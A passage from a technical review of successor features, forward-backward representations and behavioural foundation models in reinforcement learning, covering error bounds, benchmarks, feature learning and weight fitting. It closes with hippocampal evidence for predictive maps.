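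Suppose that, in the example above, B gives X and Y the same vector and both states are equally common in the data. The rewards (10, 0, 4) and (0, 10, 4) for X, Y and Z then have the same code, so the agent will behave identically under both, although one goal requires going up from state B and the other going down. The reward (1, −1, 0) has a code of zero, so the agent can't distinguish it from no reward. Multiplying that reward by 1,000 leaves the code at zero but makes the error in the agent's values 1,000 times larger. Zheng and colleagues prove that any code that is too short allows arbitrarily large errors for some rewards.

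What F and B learn to represent determines which rewards the agent handles poorly. Touati and Ollivier expect short codes to preserve long-range structure and blur local detail, because that best approximates long-run visits. In their four-room maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. This bias is sensible for navigation, where getting close is often enough, but not for a task in which one particular square is dangerous.

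Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from approximation errors. If the density is wrong by at most ε on average, the policy's value is within 3ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum, for rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the density averages 20, so a 1% error means ε = 0.2. The bound then allows a loss of 12, when no policy can earn more than 20. The bound shows that the policy approaches the optimum as the error shrinks to zero, but it is too loose to tell us much about how well a realistic agent will perform.

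Training may also fail to find the best approximation that d allows. The loss depends on the policy, the policy depends on F, and F changes with every update. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual convergence proof for TD methods does not apply here, and whether FB converges is still unknown. When they trained FB for 100,000 steps in a world with three states and three actions, its error in the density levelled off at about 0.04 instead of approaching zero.

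Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of just the policy that produced the data. For each code, it then trains a policy to choose the action that scores highest if the agent returns to the old behaviour afterwards. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one ten-millionth, but this was an easier problem because the method makes only one round of policy improvement. In principle, it therefore offers the second sense of changing the goal, acting at least as well as a stored policy, but not the third.

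It did better than FB in eight of ten simulated domains, despite FB's theoretical advantage. It scored 645 to FB's 246 with a four-legged robot, and 378 to 271 with a simulated cheetah. FB was slightly ahead with a two-legged walker, at 400 to 379. The paper gives the average gain as 24% in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another.

### Predictions that depend on the goal

In the original successor representation, a new goal changed only the reward weights, whereas in universal successor features and FB it also changes the predictions. Changing the predictions avoids evaluating every action under an outdated policy, but it also makes these methods resemble ordinary networks that take a goal and output a value.

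Di Ventura and colleagues divide methods into direct and compositional by what they learn. Direct methods learn the optimal value for each goal. The simplest are goal-conditioned networks, whose only goals are states to reach. Functional reward encoding, which is more flexible, compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code and trains on a mixture of goal-reaching, linear and randomly generated rewards. Compositional methods combine the reward with something they have learned, usually a prediction of future states or features, to get a value.

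A practical way to distinguish FB from a direct method is to try to evaluate one goal's policy under another goal. FB computes this value as F(s, a, z) · z′, where z selects the policy and z′ is the code of the other reward. A direct method has no such formula, because its output for z is a single number that already includes the reward.

| Method | What it learns | How it gets a policy for a new reward | Can it score that policy under another reward? |
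|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Future features under each stored policy | Compares the stored policies | Yes |
| Proto successor measures | Building blocks from which to assemble the successor measure of any policy | Searches for the best valid combination | Yes |
| Universal successor features | Future features under the policy for each w | Inserts w | Yes, if trained on all the features |
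| Forward-backward representations | Future states under the policy for each z | Inserts z | Yes |
| Goal-conditioned values, functional reward encoding | Optimal values for each goal | Inserts the goal | No |

Touati and colleagues found that universal successor features performed better when they trained only the product ψ(s, a, w) · w, the one number the policy needs. But as with Chua and colleagues' method, nothing then ensures that ψ(s, a, w) · w′ is correct for other weights w′. A network trained this way is structured like a compositional method but may have learned no more than a direct one. Training B requires FB's full loss, so FB still keeps its predictions separate from reward.

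The methods in the last three rows also depend on practice goals. Di Ventura and colleagues call such training "pseudo reward-free" because it uses rewards unrelated to the later task. Successor features with GPI and the basic form of proto successor measures can learn from any set of policies without rewards, but must then search or compare policies once they are given the goal.

Di Ventura and colleagues compared three of the methods in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. GPI lost value because it had too few stored policies. Universal successor features lost value because their features could not express every reward. FB did not have this problem, but its short code could not represent the successor measure exactly. Longer codes reduced that error but increased the error from generalizing across goals. All three methods had similar total error.

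### The 2022 benchmark

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether agents trained without rewards could compete with agents trained for a task. They used 13 tasks in four simulated environments. One was reaching 20 goals in a maze, and the other 12 were four kinds of movement each for a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The agents learned only from recorded data, which three exploration methods had gathered without the tasks' rewards.

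They compared FB with universal successor features built on ten kinds of base features. After training, each agent received 10,000 states labelled with rewards and used them to compute its code or weights. In the maze, it received the goal itself instead. They measured the agents against TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards included.

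FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average and 85% on the most favourable dataset. The best successor features reached 74%, using Laplacian features, which vary smoothly along the paths an agent can take. Most of the other features worked well in some environments and badly in others.

These percentages compare FB with an algorithm that used the same data, not with the best possible behaviour. On one dataset, even TD3 did badly with the four-legged robot. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues described the experiments as small-scale.

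The ranking has not been stable either. Zheng and colleagues noted that later papers reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks, so they reimplemented seven methods with shared settings where possible. With the walker, a method that learns from distances between states scored 619, FB scored 400, and Laplacian features fell to 228.

### A humanoid that can follow any reward

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used FB to train Meta Motivo, an agent that controls a simulated human body, which is much harder to control than the bodies in earlier FB work. A behavioural foundation model is a pretrained agent that returns a policy for any reward it is given, and Meta Motivo was the first for a humanoid. Its state consists of 358 numbers describing the body's posture and velocity, and each action sets 69 joint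 targets.

Random exploration helps little with such a body because random actions mostly make it fall over. Ordinary FB training also doesn't favour walking over the many ways of twitching on the floor. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added 8,902 recordings of human movement, about 29 hours, which contained postures but no actions or rewards. The agent also practised in the simulator for 30 million steps.

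The recordings enter training through the goal codes. Averaging B over the states in a recording gives the code of a policy that should visit similar states. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell whether a state and code come from a recording or from the agent. The policy then maximizes

F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z),

where Q is the long-run reward for producing states that the discriminator takes for human ones, and α sets its importance.

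The tests covered 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 unseen recordings to imitate. The specialists in the table trained from scratch on each reward, pose or recording.

| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 (TD3) |
| Success in reaching poses | 48% | 66% | 98% (TD3) |
| Success in imitating unseen recordings | 83% | 84% | 94% (PHC, a motion-tracking method) |

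Across all the tests, the basic model reached 73.4% of the specialists' performance. On the reward tests alone, it reached 61%, and the larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72%. A planner with access to the true simulator earned 17.8% more than the basic model, but took at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including the time to compute the code.

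The results fall well short of optimal behaviour, partly by design. The policy maximizes a sum of two terms, so even perfect training would not make it optimal for the reward alone. Similarly, Piray and Daw's agent is penalized for departing from a default policy. Fifty human judges found Meta Motivo's movements more natural than TD3's in 83% of the reward tasks, and TD3's more natural in 4%. They judged the two agents to accomplish the intended behaviour about equally often, even though TD3 earned more reward. The reward functions left out much of what people expect of a walk or a jump, and Meta Motivo learned some of it from the recordings.

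The recordings also limit Meta Motivo, which has trouble with movements on the ground because they are unlike most of the data. It also perceives only its own body, so no reward can make it pick up an object or find its way through a building. *OMG* (2026), a paper on generating robot movements from language and audio, describes Meta Motivo and a successor, BFM-Zero, as operating close to low-level execution.

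### Narrow data and useless practice goals

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset by maximizing F(s, a, z) · z may choose an action that never occurs in the data because the network overestimates its score. The agent cannot try the action and discover the error. The problem recurs for each of the thousands of random codes used in training. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB models trained on data with poor coverage tend to collapse to a few policies.

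One remedy is to keep the policy near the recorded actions. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes FB-AW, which weights recorded actions by how much better than average they appear to be for the current code. According to the survey, this gives stable performance on datasets of near-optimal movements. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained FB-AW on all 30 million transitions from a training run of their own humanoid agent, with the same number of updates. Despite this broad data, however, FB-AW performed substantially worse than their agent, which had practised in the simulator.

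A poor choice of practice goals can also waste training. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that most methods draw codes uniformly from all directions, while an agent's possible behaviours differ in only a few. A walker can vary its speed and height, but most random combinations of 50 features describe nothing it can influence. For those combinations, every policy earns almost the same return, so the agent learns little about which policies are better.

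They measure this by the variance in return between policies. Let λ₁ to λ_d be the variances of the policies' successor features along d perpendicular directions. For random codes of length 1, the average variance in return is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d.

If behaviour varies along five directions with variance 1 and not at all along the others, the average variance is 1 when d = 5 but 0.1 when d = 50. Some systems, including the one by Tirinzoni and colleagues, use codes of length √d, which multiplies the variance by d and cancels the decline. Even then, a random code gives a much weaker signal than a code of the same length that points along one of the five useful directions.

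Bendib and colleagues instead make their practice codes from stretches of behaviour in the data. They add up the discounted features of a stretch and scale the result to length 1. This raised performance after training by an average of 20% across several environments and base methods. Benchmarks tend to reward recognizable movements such as walking and jumping, which suits the method. The method should help less when a goal calls for behaviour unlike anything in the data.

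### Unknown rewards and changing worlds

In the benchmarks, the agent receives thousands of states labelled with rewards. If the reward is a person's approval or the price of electricity, the agent may have to act to find out what it is. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) use the pretrained agent itself to explore, without changing its networks. At each step, their method estimates the reward weights from the rewards seen so far. It then picks a code whose policy is expected either to earn a high return under that estimate or to visit features the agent has rarely observed. As the uncertainty shrinks, the chosen codes should approach the right one.

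They showed that the method explores sensibly in a 9 by 9 grid, but it is still a proof of concept. Searching for the best code by gradient descent was unstable, so they chose among random codes instead. They have also not yet proved a useful limit on how much reward the agent loses while it searches.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of adaptation with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many rewarded tasks and learns to work out a new one from a few episodes. In a 9 by 9 grid with a different reward for each cell, the meta-learning agent needed many training rewards before it could handle new ones. The behavioural foundation models could handle new rewards without any training rewards, as long as the layout of the grid stayed the same. They failed when the training data included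 several layouts because they averaged the futures from all of them, the problem Bobrin and colleagues had identified.

Their remedy is a network that estimates the current dynamics from recent states and actions. The agent treats this estimate as part of its state. They tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to imitate recorded movements in varying wind and gravity. A model trained under normal conditions had an average position error of 117.2 under those conditions. Training across all the conditions raised the error to 132.7 without the new network and 121.5 with it. Under more extreme conditions than any in training, the error was 194.7 for the model trained under normal conditions. Training across all the conditions reduced it to 151.6 without the network and 145.9 with it.

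The full system, MetaBFM, combines this network with both kinds of learning. Its policy maximizes a weighted mixture of two values, one from successor features and one learned from training rewards and curiosity. The weights are inputs, so the user can switch the same agent between pursuing a familiar reward, exploring, and using its successor features to pursue a new reward.

In one test, MetaBFM trained on 10,000 walkers with different bodies and joints and was rewarded only for walking forward. On new bodies, it walked about as well as a purely meta-learning agent. When the reward changed to walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch, the meta-learning agent failed to respond to the change. MetaBFM kept improving over many episodes, well beyond the two per body it had in training. It needed this experience to identify the new reward, but it did not retrain its networks.

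A harder test used MetaWorld, a set of tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects on a table. MetaBFM matched the meta-learning agent on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks in all three modes. Grigsby and colleagues then gave it a simpler new goal in all 50 environments, moving to hidden target states that it had visited while exploring. Its performance improved steadily in the successor-feature mode and stayed near chance in the other two. The agent could adapt to a new reward when it could already produce the required movements, but it did not gain a new manipulation skill from the reward alone.

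## Which goals the features and weights can express

The base features φ determine which goals the reward weights w can describe. With d features, the agent can represent all rewards of the form φ · w and no others, a set called the span of the features. If no weights describe a goal, the agent may fail at it even if it can make every movement the goal requires.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, points out that the values and policies depend only on the features' span, the set of all their weighted sums. An agent with one feature for light and one for water could replace them with their sum and difference and still express the same goals. A new feature adds goals only if it is not a weighted sum of the others. In a maze of 1,000 squares, an agent needs 1,000 independent features to represent every possible reward. With 50, almost any reward drawn at random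 lies outside the span.

### Fitting weights to rewards

The agent usually receives a sample of states labelled with rewards and has to work out the weights. The standard method is least squares, which picks the w that minimizes the average of (r − φ · w)². Setting the derivative to zero gives E[φφᵀ]w = E[φr], and therefore

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

E[φφᵀ] is a d by d matrix containing the average product of every pair of features, and E[φr] lists the average product of each feature with the reward. The matrix does not involve the reward, so the agent can compute and invert it in advance. For each new goal, the agent only has to estimate the d averages in E[φr]. Ollivier shows that forward-backward representations fit the same pattern, with features derived from the backward network.

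If the reward is in the span of the features and the samples are varied enough, least squares recovers it exactly. Otherwise, as Di Ventura and colleagues note, the agent can still use the best linear approximation. In the earlier three-state example, with γ = 0.5, no weights on light and water can produce the rewards 0, 3 and −1. If the sample contains the three states equally often, least squares gives light a weight of −4/3 and water a weight of 5/3.

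| State | True reward | Fitted reward | True value | Value from fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| B | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 0.33 | −2 | 0.67 |

Each fitted reward is wrong by 4/3. The errors cancel in the value of B, but they accumulate in the value of C because the agent stays there and the same error is added on every step. As a result, C, the worst of the three states, looks better than A.

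### From reward errors to value errors

Suppose the fitted reward is wrong by at most δ on any step. For a fixed policy, the first step can then add an error of δ to the value, the second γδ, and so on:

|Qπ(s, a) − ψπ(s, a) · w| ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value can be wrong by up to 1. This error is minor if the agent earns a reward close to 1 on every step, because its return is then close to 100. If the agent earns only a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the error can be as large as its entire return. In the example, the error at state C reaches the limit, which is (4/3)/0.5 = 8/3.

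The possible loss doubles when the agent uses these values to choose a policy, as in the bound for generalized policy improvement, so the agent could lose up to 2 in the numerical case. Least squares minimizes the average squared error, which does not control δ, the largest error on any step. A fit with a tiny average error can be badly wrong in a rare state, and that may be the one state that matters for the goal.

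### Goals that no weights describe

*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) gives the example of a reward, exp(−(φ − a)²), that peaks when the feature φ equals a preferred value a. Suppose φ is a robot's distance from a person and the robot should stay 2 metres away. A positive weight on distance makes the robot retreat and a negative one makes it approach, but no weight makes it stop at 2 metres.

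The successor features do not contain the necessary information either. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted sum of distances is 200 both for a robot that always stays at 2 metres and for one that is equally likely to be at 0 or 4 metres on each step. Yet the first receives a reward of 1 per step and the second about 0.02. A designer can fix this by adding the reward peak itself as a feature, but must know before training that 2 metres will matter.

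Goals that depend on combinations of properties cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent collects orange and blue boxes and triangles, and has one feature for each colour and each shape. Whatever the weights, the rewards for an orange box and a blue triangle add up to the same total as those for an orange triangle and a blue box. The agent therefore can't represent a goal that rewards only orange boxes and blue triangles. If all four kinds of object are equally common, least squares assigns a reward of 0.5 to each, and the agent collects them indiscriminately.

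Rewards that depend on the past are harder to repair. A robot might earn a reward of 1 for reaching a desk only if it has already picked up a cup. If its state records only its location, the features at the desk are the same with or without the cup. If the robot had the cup in half of the sampled visits, the fitted reward is 0.5 either way, and the robot has no reason to fetch the cup first. Murphy's example of the sheared sheep in Minecraft has the same structure.

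The remedy is to add a memory of past events to the state. In the object-collection task that Reinke and Alameda-Pineda used, the state consisted of 100 numbers for the agent's position and 12 for the objects it had already collected. But those 12 numbers allow 4,096 combinations, and the agent's predictions have to cover the ones it encounters. Someone must also decide before training which events to record.

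### Using past rewards as features

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, proved that generalized policy improvement (GPI) keeps a guarantee outside the span. Let r be the true reward, r̂ a nearby reward that the features can express, and rⱼ the reward for which stored policy j is optimal. If the agent's estimates of the stored policies' values under r̂ are wrong by at most ε, the GPI policy falls short of the optimum by at most

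[2/(1 − γ)] (max |r − r̂| + minⱼ max |r̂ − rⱼ| + ε).

The first term is the doubled error from above, and the other two correspond to the terms in the original GPI theorem. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the true reward moves away from the span.

Barreto and colleagues also proposed using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. Suppose d unknown features underlie all the tasks, and the agent has d tasks whose weights are linearly independent. Each unknown feature is then a weighted sum of those tasks' rewards, and so is any goal the features can express. The successor features become ordinary action values, which give each stored policy's return on each earlier task, and the agent can learn them from the rewards it observes. When Barreto and colleagues instead learned features and successor features together, training was unstable because each depended on the other.

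The method was tested in a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw the room through first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels. All the training tasks had positive rewards, but the agent had good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately, even when some objects carried penalties. Agents that learned each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning eventually matched or outperformed this agent on some tasks.

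A further test used training tasks chosen so that they could only represent equal rewards for two of the four object types. The agent then faced goals in which those two rewards differed. Transfer was worse on some of these goals, but usually not by much. The agent could still represent the rewards for the other two types exactly, which probably limited the loss.

A wide span does not guarantee good behaviour. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the sign of every training reward, which leaves the span unchanged but makes standing still the best policy for every training task. GPI would then have only policies that stand still to work with, even for a goal that could be represented perfectly.

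### Predicting a distribution over features

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda removed the requirement that rewards be linear in the features. Their agent learns how often it will encounter each possible value of the feature list:

ξπ(s, a, φ) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the features at step t equal φ).

For any reward function R, the value of an action is the sum of ξπ(s, a, φ)R(φ) over all feature values. ξπ would distinguish the robot that stays at 2 metres from the one that is at 0 or 4 metres because their distances have different distributions, even though the average is the same.

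They compared this method with successor features on 300 object-collection tasks. When the rewards were nearly linear, with an average error of 0.125 under the best linear fit, the two performed about equally. When the average error was 1.625, successor features earned less than half as much reward as this method. In a driving task, the features were the distances to three markers, and the rewards peaked at preferred distances. Successor features did worse there than Q-learning, which transferred nothing between tasks.

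This approach makes the prediction problem much larger. The driving agent divided each distance into 11 bins, so covering every combination would take 1,331 entries for three features and about 26 billion for ten. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda instead predicted each feature's bins separately, which takes 33 entries for three features. This works only if the reward is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, so it would fail again on the goal of collecting only orange boxes and blue triangles.

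When the features take a finite number of values, the method is equivalent to giving each combination of values its own feature and using linear weights again. It can therefore express more goals, but it still depends on φ. If the original features omit the cup, the predicted distribution will too. When the agents had to learn their features, the advantage disappeared and both methods performed about equally.

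*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) changes how the agent encodes the goal by using two stages. The agent first computes z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], then computes the final code z = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], whose features depend on z₁. Neural networks can then approximate any continuous rule that turns rewards into codes and gives the zero reward a code of zero. However, the proof uses a first code with one number for every state, and short feature lists are meant to avoid codes that long.

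### Learning features without knowing the goal

Hand-written features suit a robot whose designers know roughly which tasks it will perform. Otherwise, the features can be learned, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists three ways to do this. An autoencoder compresses each state into features from which a second network can reconstruct it. Factorizing the successor measure keeps the information that best predicts future states. Latent prediction trains the features so that those of the current state, together with the action, predict those of the next state.

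*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses the eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities as features. Each eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over states and actions that one step multiplies by a constant, λ, so its discounted future sum is the pattern multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). The agent can therefore calculate its successor features and only has to learn the weights. If it keeps only some of the eigenvectors, it still cannot represent every reward.

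Ollivier worked out which features are best when nothing is known about future goals. The same features turned out to be best for random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and rewards scattered over a few random places. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, these features capture how rewards vary over long distances. With γ close to 0, fine local differences matter more. The result holds approximately for policies that stay close to a reference policy, and Ollivier leaves an algorithm for learning these features to future work.

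He also proved that prediction error is a poor measure of feature quality. For random dense rewards or random goals, the average squared error in the Bellman equation equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features. In a maze with 1,000 squares and four actions, any 50 independent features therefore give an average squared error of 3,950, although some sets lead to much better behaviour than others.

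### Features that collapse

Chua and colleagues describe the extreme case, a collapse in which every state has the same features and the prediction error is zero. These features can express only constant rewards. In a task that never ends, every policy earns the same return under a constant reward, so the agent cannot represent a goal that favours one action over another. When they trained a network to minimise this error in a two-room maze, the successor features of different states became almost identical.

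Their remedy trains the product ψ · w as an action value and also prevents the reward error from changing the features. If the reward error can change the features, they can shrink towards zero when rewards are rare, because predicting zero reward is then nearly always right. Allowing these changes made learning worse in a four-room environment.

Chua and colleagues also switched their agent from making a simulated cheetah run forward to making it run backward, making it run faster or controlling a different body. The agent outperformed the comparison methods in all three cases. In a four-room maze with slippery floors, it kept learning when at least 30% of actions in the slippery rooms went wrong, while the other successor-feature methods failed on the second task. But the agent used the rewards of the tasks it was practising to shape its features, and it continued to train its networks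 after each change. The results therefore show that it can relearn quickly, but they don't show that new weights alone are enough.

In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features without rewards by predicting the features of the next state (latent prediction). An agent can solve this objective trivially by giving every state a list of zeros, since it then predicts the next list perfectly. A common precaution is to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of the network. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevented complete collapse, but the features of different states still grew more alike during training.

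They added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared entries of E[φφᵀ] − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Least squares also inverts E[φφᵀ] to fit the weights. If two features are nearly identical, small errors in the sampled rewards can produce large errors in the weights. The penalty therefore keeps the features distinct and makes the fit more stable.

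On 16 movement tasks with 512 features, the new method had an average return of 586, compared with 580 for proto successor measures, 576 for forward-backward representations and 170 for features from an untrained network. The differences were much larger on some individual tasks. Forward-backward representations scored 977 to the new method's 493 at making a walker flip, while the new method led 733 to 567 on a jumping task for a four-legged robot. Its advantage was clearer on datasets that covered few behaviours, where it beat all the comparison methods on five of six tasks. It learns its features without guessing the outcomes of actions missing from the data, which probably helps on such datasets.

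### Choosing weights for the behaviour they produce

Least squares can also give poor weights for a given span. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that it favors the states that make up most of the samples. In the three-state example, if 98% of the samples came from C, the fitted reward there would be −0.98, close to the true −1, but the errors in A and B would grow to about 2.

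An agent can behave well with inaccurate rewards if they lead it to the right states. Tu and colleagues prove that the loss from using a fitted reward is at most

(difference in future visits) × (largest reward error),

where the first factor compares the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for the fitted one. It adds up the differences in expected discounted visits over all states, from the starting state where this total is largest. The total cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ), which gives the earlier limit of 2δ/(1 − γ). If the two policies visit the same states equally often, the loss is zero however wrong the fitted reward is.

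In the three-state example, weights of −3 for light and −1 for water give rewards of −3, −1 and −4. Each reward is wrong by at least 3, compared with 4/3 under least squares. But the resulting values of −5.5 for A, −5 for B and −8 for C rank the states correctly, while the least-squares weights rank C above A.

The agent doesn't know the best policy's future visits when it chooses the weights. Tu and colleagues therefore use the ranking of rewards as a substitute. They divide the sampled states into a high-reward group and a low-reward group, start from the least-squares weights, and adjust them to reduce

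log Σ exp(−φ · w) + log Σ exp(φ · w).

The first sum runs over the high-reward states and the second over the low-reward states. The largest contributions come from high-reward states with low fitted rewards and low-reward states with high fitted rewards. Another term keeps the fitted rewards close to those from least squares. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the features and policies unchanged.

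The method raised the average success rate from 28.7% to 35.1% across nine navigation and manipulation tasks and five kinds of learned features. Two methods that adjusted the weights using 20 extra episodes of experience reached 20.8% and 27.7%. The largest gain, from 32.6% to 45.3%, came with the features of *TD-JEPA* (2025), which learns them by latent prediction. When the agents saw only images, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 6 percentage points. The method also improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

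Adding features can make it harder to choose the weights. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500 without adding reward samples. The success rate fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with least squares and from 87.7% to 79.6% with their method. They acknowledge that preserving the ranking does not guarantee the right behaviour, and the best balance between the two terms depends on how rare the rewards are. Their method searches only among weights for the existing features, so it can't express a goal that depends on something those features omit.

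### Adding a feature after training

If a goal depends on something the features omit, the agent must add a feature and learn its discounted future sum under each stored policy, even if the dynamics have not changed. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda point out that features learned from early tasks may miss a distinction that affects reward only in later tasks. Revising the features would also make the successor features stored for older tasks unusable. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) warns of instability and interference when features and successor features must both adapt to changing dynamics.

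Separating predictions from reward therefore lets an agent change goals with little new learning only if the features, chosen before the new goal was known, can express it. The robot trained on distance alone can switch from approaching people to avoiding them with a single new weight, but to keep 2 metres away it needs a new feature and new predictions.

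## Evidence for successor-like codes in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have to infer from recordings whether animal brains store predictions like those that designers build into artificial agents. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals need for memory and navigation.

### Place cells and the predictive map

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. It might fire eight times a second in the middle of the field and hardly at all elsewhere. Different cells have different place fields, so researchers can work out where a rat is from the activity of many cells. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

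Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* that the hippocampus represents each state by the states the animal expects to follow it, whereas the traditional view is that place cells represent the animal's current location. When someone leaves work, for example, their hippocampal activity would already reflect the commute, the stop at their children's school and, more weakly, home.

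Under the successor representation (SR), a cell with preferred place s′ should fire at place s in proportion to M(s, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s. The cell's place field is the column of M for s′, and the activity of all the cells while the animal is at s is the row for s. As in artificial agents, the map could stay the same when only the rewards change.

An ordinary place field can't confirm this hypothesis. If an animal wanders evenly around an open room, M(s, s′) is largest when the animal is at s′ and falls off in every direction, because an animal close to s′ is likely to be there soon. The result is a round field, much like that of a cell that signals only position. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* points out that the SR gets this shape from counting transitions alone, without any built-in representation of space. To tell the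 two accounts apart, researchers need situations in which the animal's expected future differs from what its position alone would suggest.

### Fields that stretch backwards

Suppose a rat on a practised route always runs from left to right along a track, and γ is 0.9 per step. From k steps before s′, the rat is certain to arrive in k steps, so M(s, s′) is 0.9ᵏ. Once past s′ it doesn't return, so M(s, s′) is 0. If the rat instead steps left or right at random on a long track, the column of M for s′ is symmetrical around s′, and each step away from s′ multiplies the value by (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ, which is about 0.63.

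| Predicted firing, relative to the peak | 3 steps before | 2 before | 1 before | At s′ | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs left to right | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps left or right at random | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Real cells respond to patches of floor rather than single points, so their fields don't have a sharp edge. But the fields should spread towards the start of the route with practice.

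Place fields shift backwards more in some parts of the hippocampus than in others. Signals pass through the hippocampus from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (Keck, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that place fields shift backwards in both regions on linear and circular tracks, but less in CA3. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) describes the backward skew of place fields as prominent in CA1 and largely absent in CA3.

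The skew is good evidence that experience of a route shapes place fields, but weaker evidence for the SR in particular. Any learning rule that strengthens connections from each cell to the next one along the route will make the later cell start firing earlier.

### Barriers and locked doors

The SR also predicts that a place field should stop at a long wall or bend round its end, because M is close to zero between neighbouring places on opposite sides of the wall. If a barrier appears in a familiar place, the fields that used to extend across it should shrink.

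In the earlier example of a row of ten squares, before the barrier between squares 5 and 6 appears, the cell for square 6 fires at square 1 with 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its peak strength. Once the predictions are correct again, the cell should be silent on squares 1 to 5. If the rat learns by TD alone, the firing should disappear at square 5 first and at square 1 last.

Some recordings fit this prediction. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) cites the reorganization of place fields after a forced detour as one observation that the SR explains. However, a new barrier blocks a route, adds a new object with a new surface, and changes how the rat walks, all at the same time.

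*Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2021) separated these factors. Five rats searched for food in four identical boxes, joined in a square by doors that they could push open. The researchers could lock a door in one or both directions without changing how it looked. In some sessions they locked one door completely, and in others they made all four doors one-way. They compared place fields using only data recorded while the rats were foraging, so that differences in speed and direction would not affect the results.

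The rats soon pushed less on the locked doors, so they had learned the change, but their CA1 place cells showed no sign of it. Firing maps recorded before and after a door was locked were as similar as maps from two sessions with every door open. Of 261 place cells recorded in the sequences with one locked door, only 13 changed in a way that could reflect the lock, no more than changed between two identical sessions. Place fields near the doors did not move, shrink or weaken either.

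This is the most direct evidence against the predictive map in CA1, because an SR code must change when a transition becomes impossible. Duvelle and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted changes might appear when animals repeat the same routes and so follow a more consistent policy. If a foraging rat rarely goes through a door, closing that door removes few predicted visits to the next box. Most fields near the doors did not extend through them even when the doors were open.

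In a second experiment, described in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022), rats had to find their way around six transparent barriers in a 90-centimetre arena. The researchers moved the barriers before each session, choosing among 924 possible arrangements, and recorded up to 295 place cells at once. From one session to the next, 58% of the comparisons between a cell's firing maps were stable, as were 87% of the comparisons between the whole population's activity at a given spot.

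Replay reflected knowledge of the barriers instead. Replay is a burst of activity, often while the animal pauses, in which place cells fire rapidly in the order of a possible route. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the replayed routes matched the current arrangement more closely than at least 95% of the alternatives. The match appeared early in each session.

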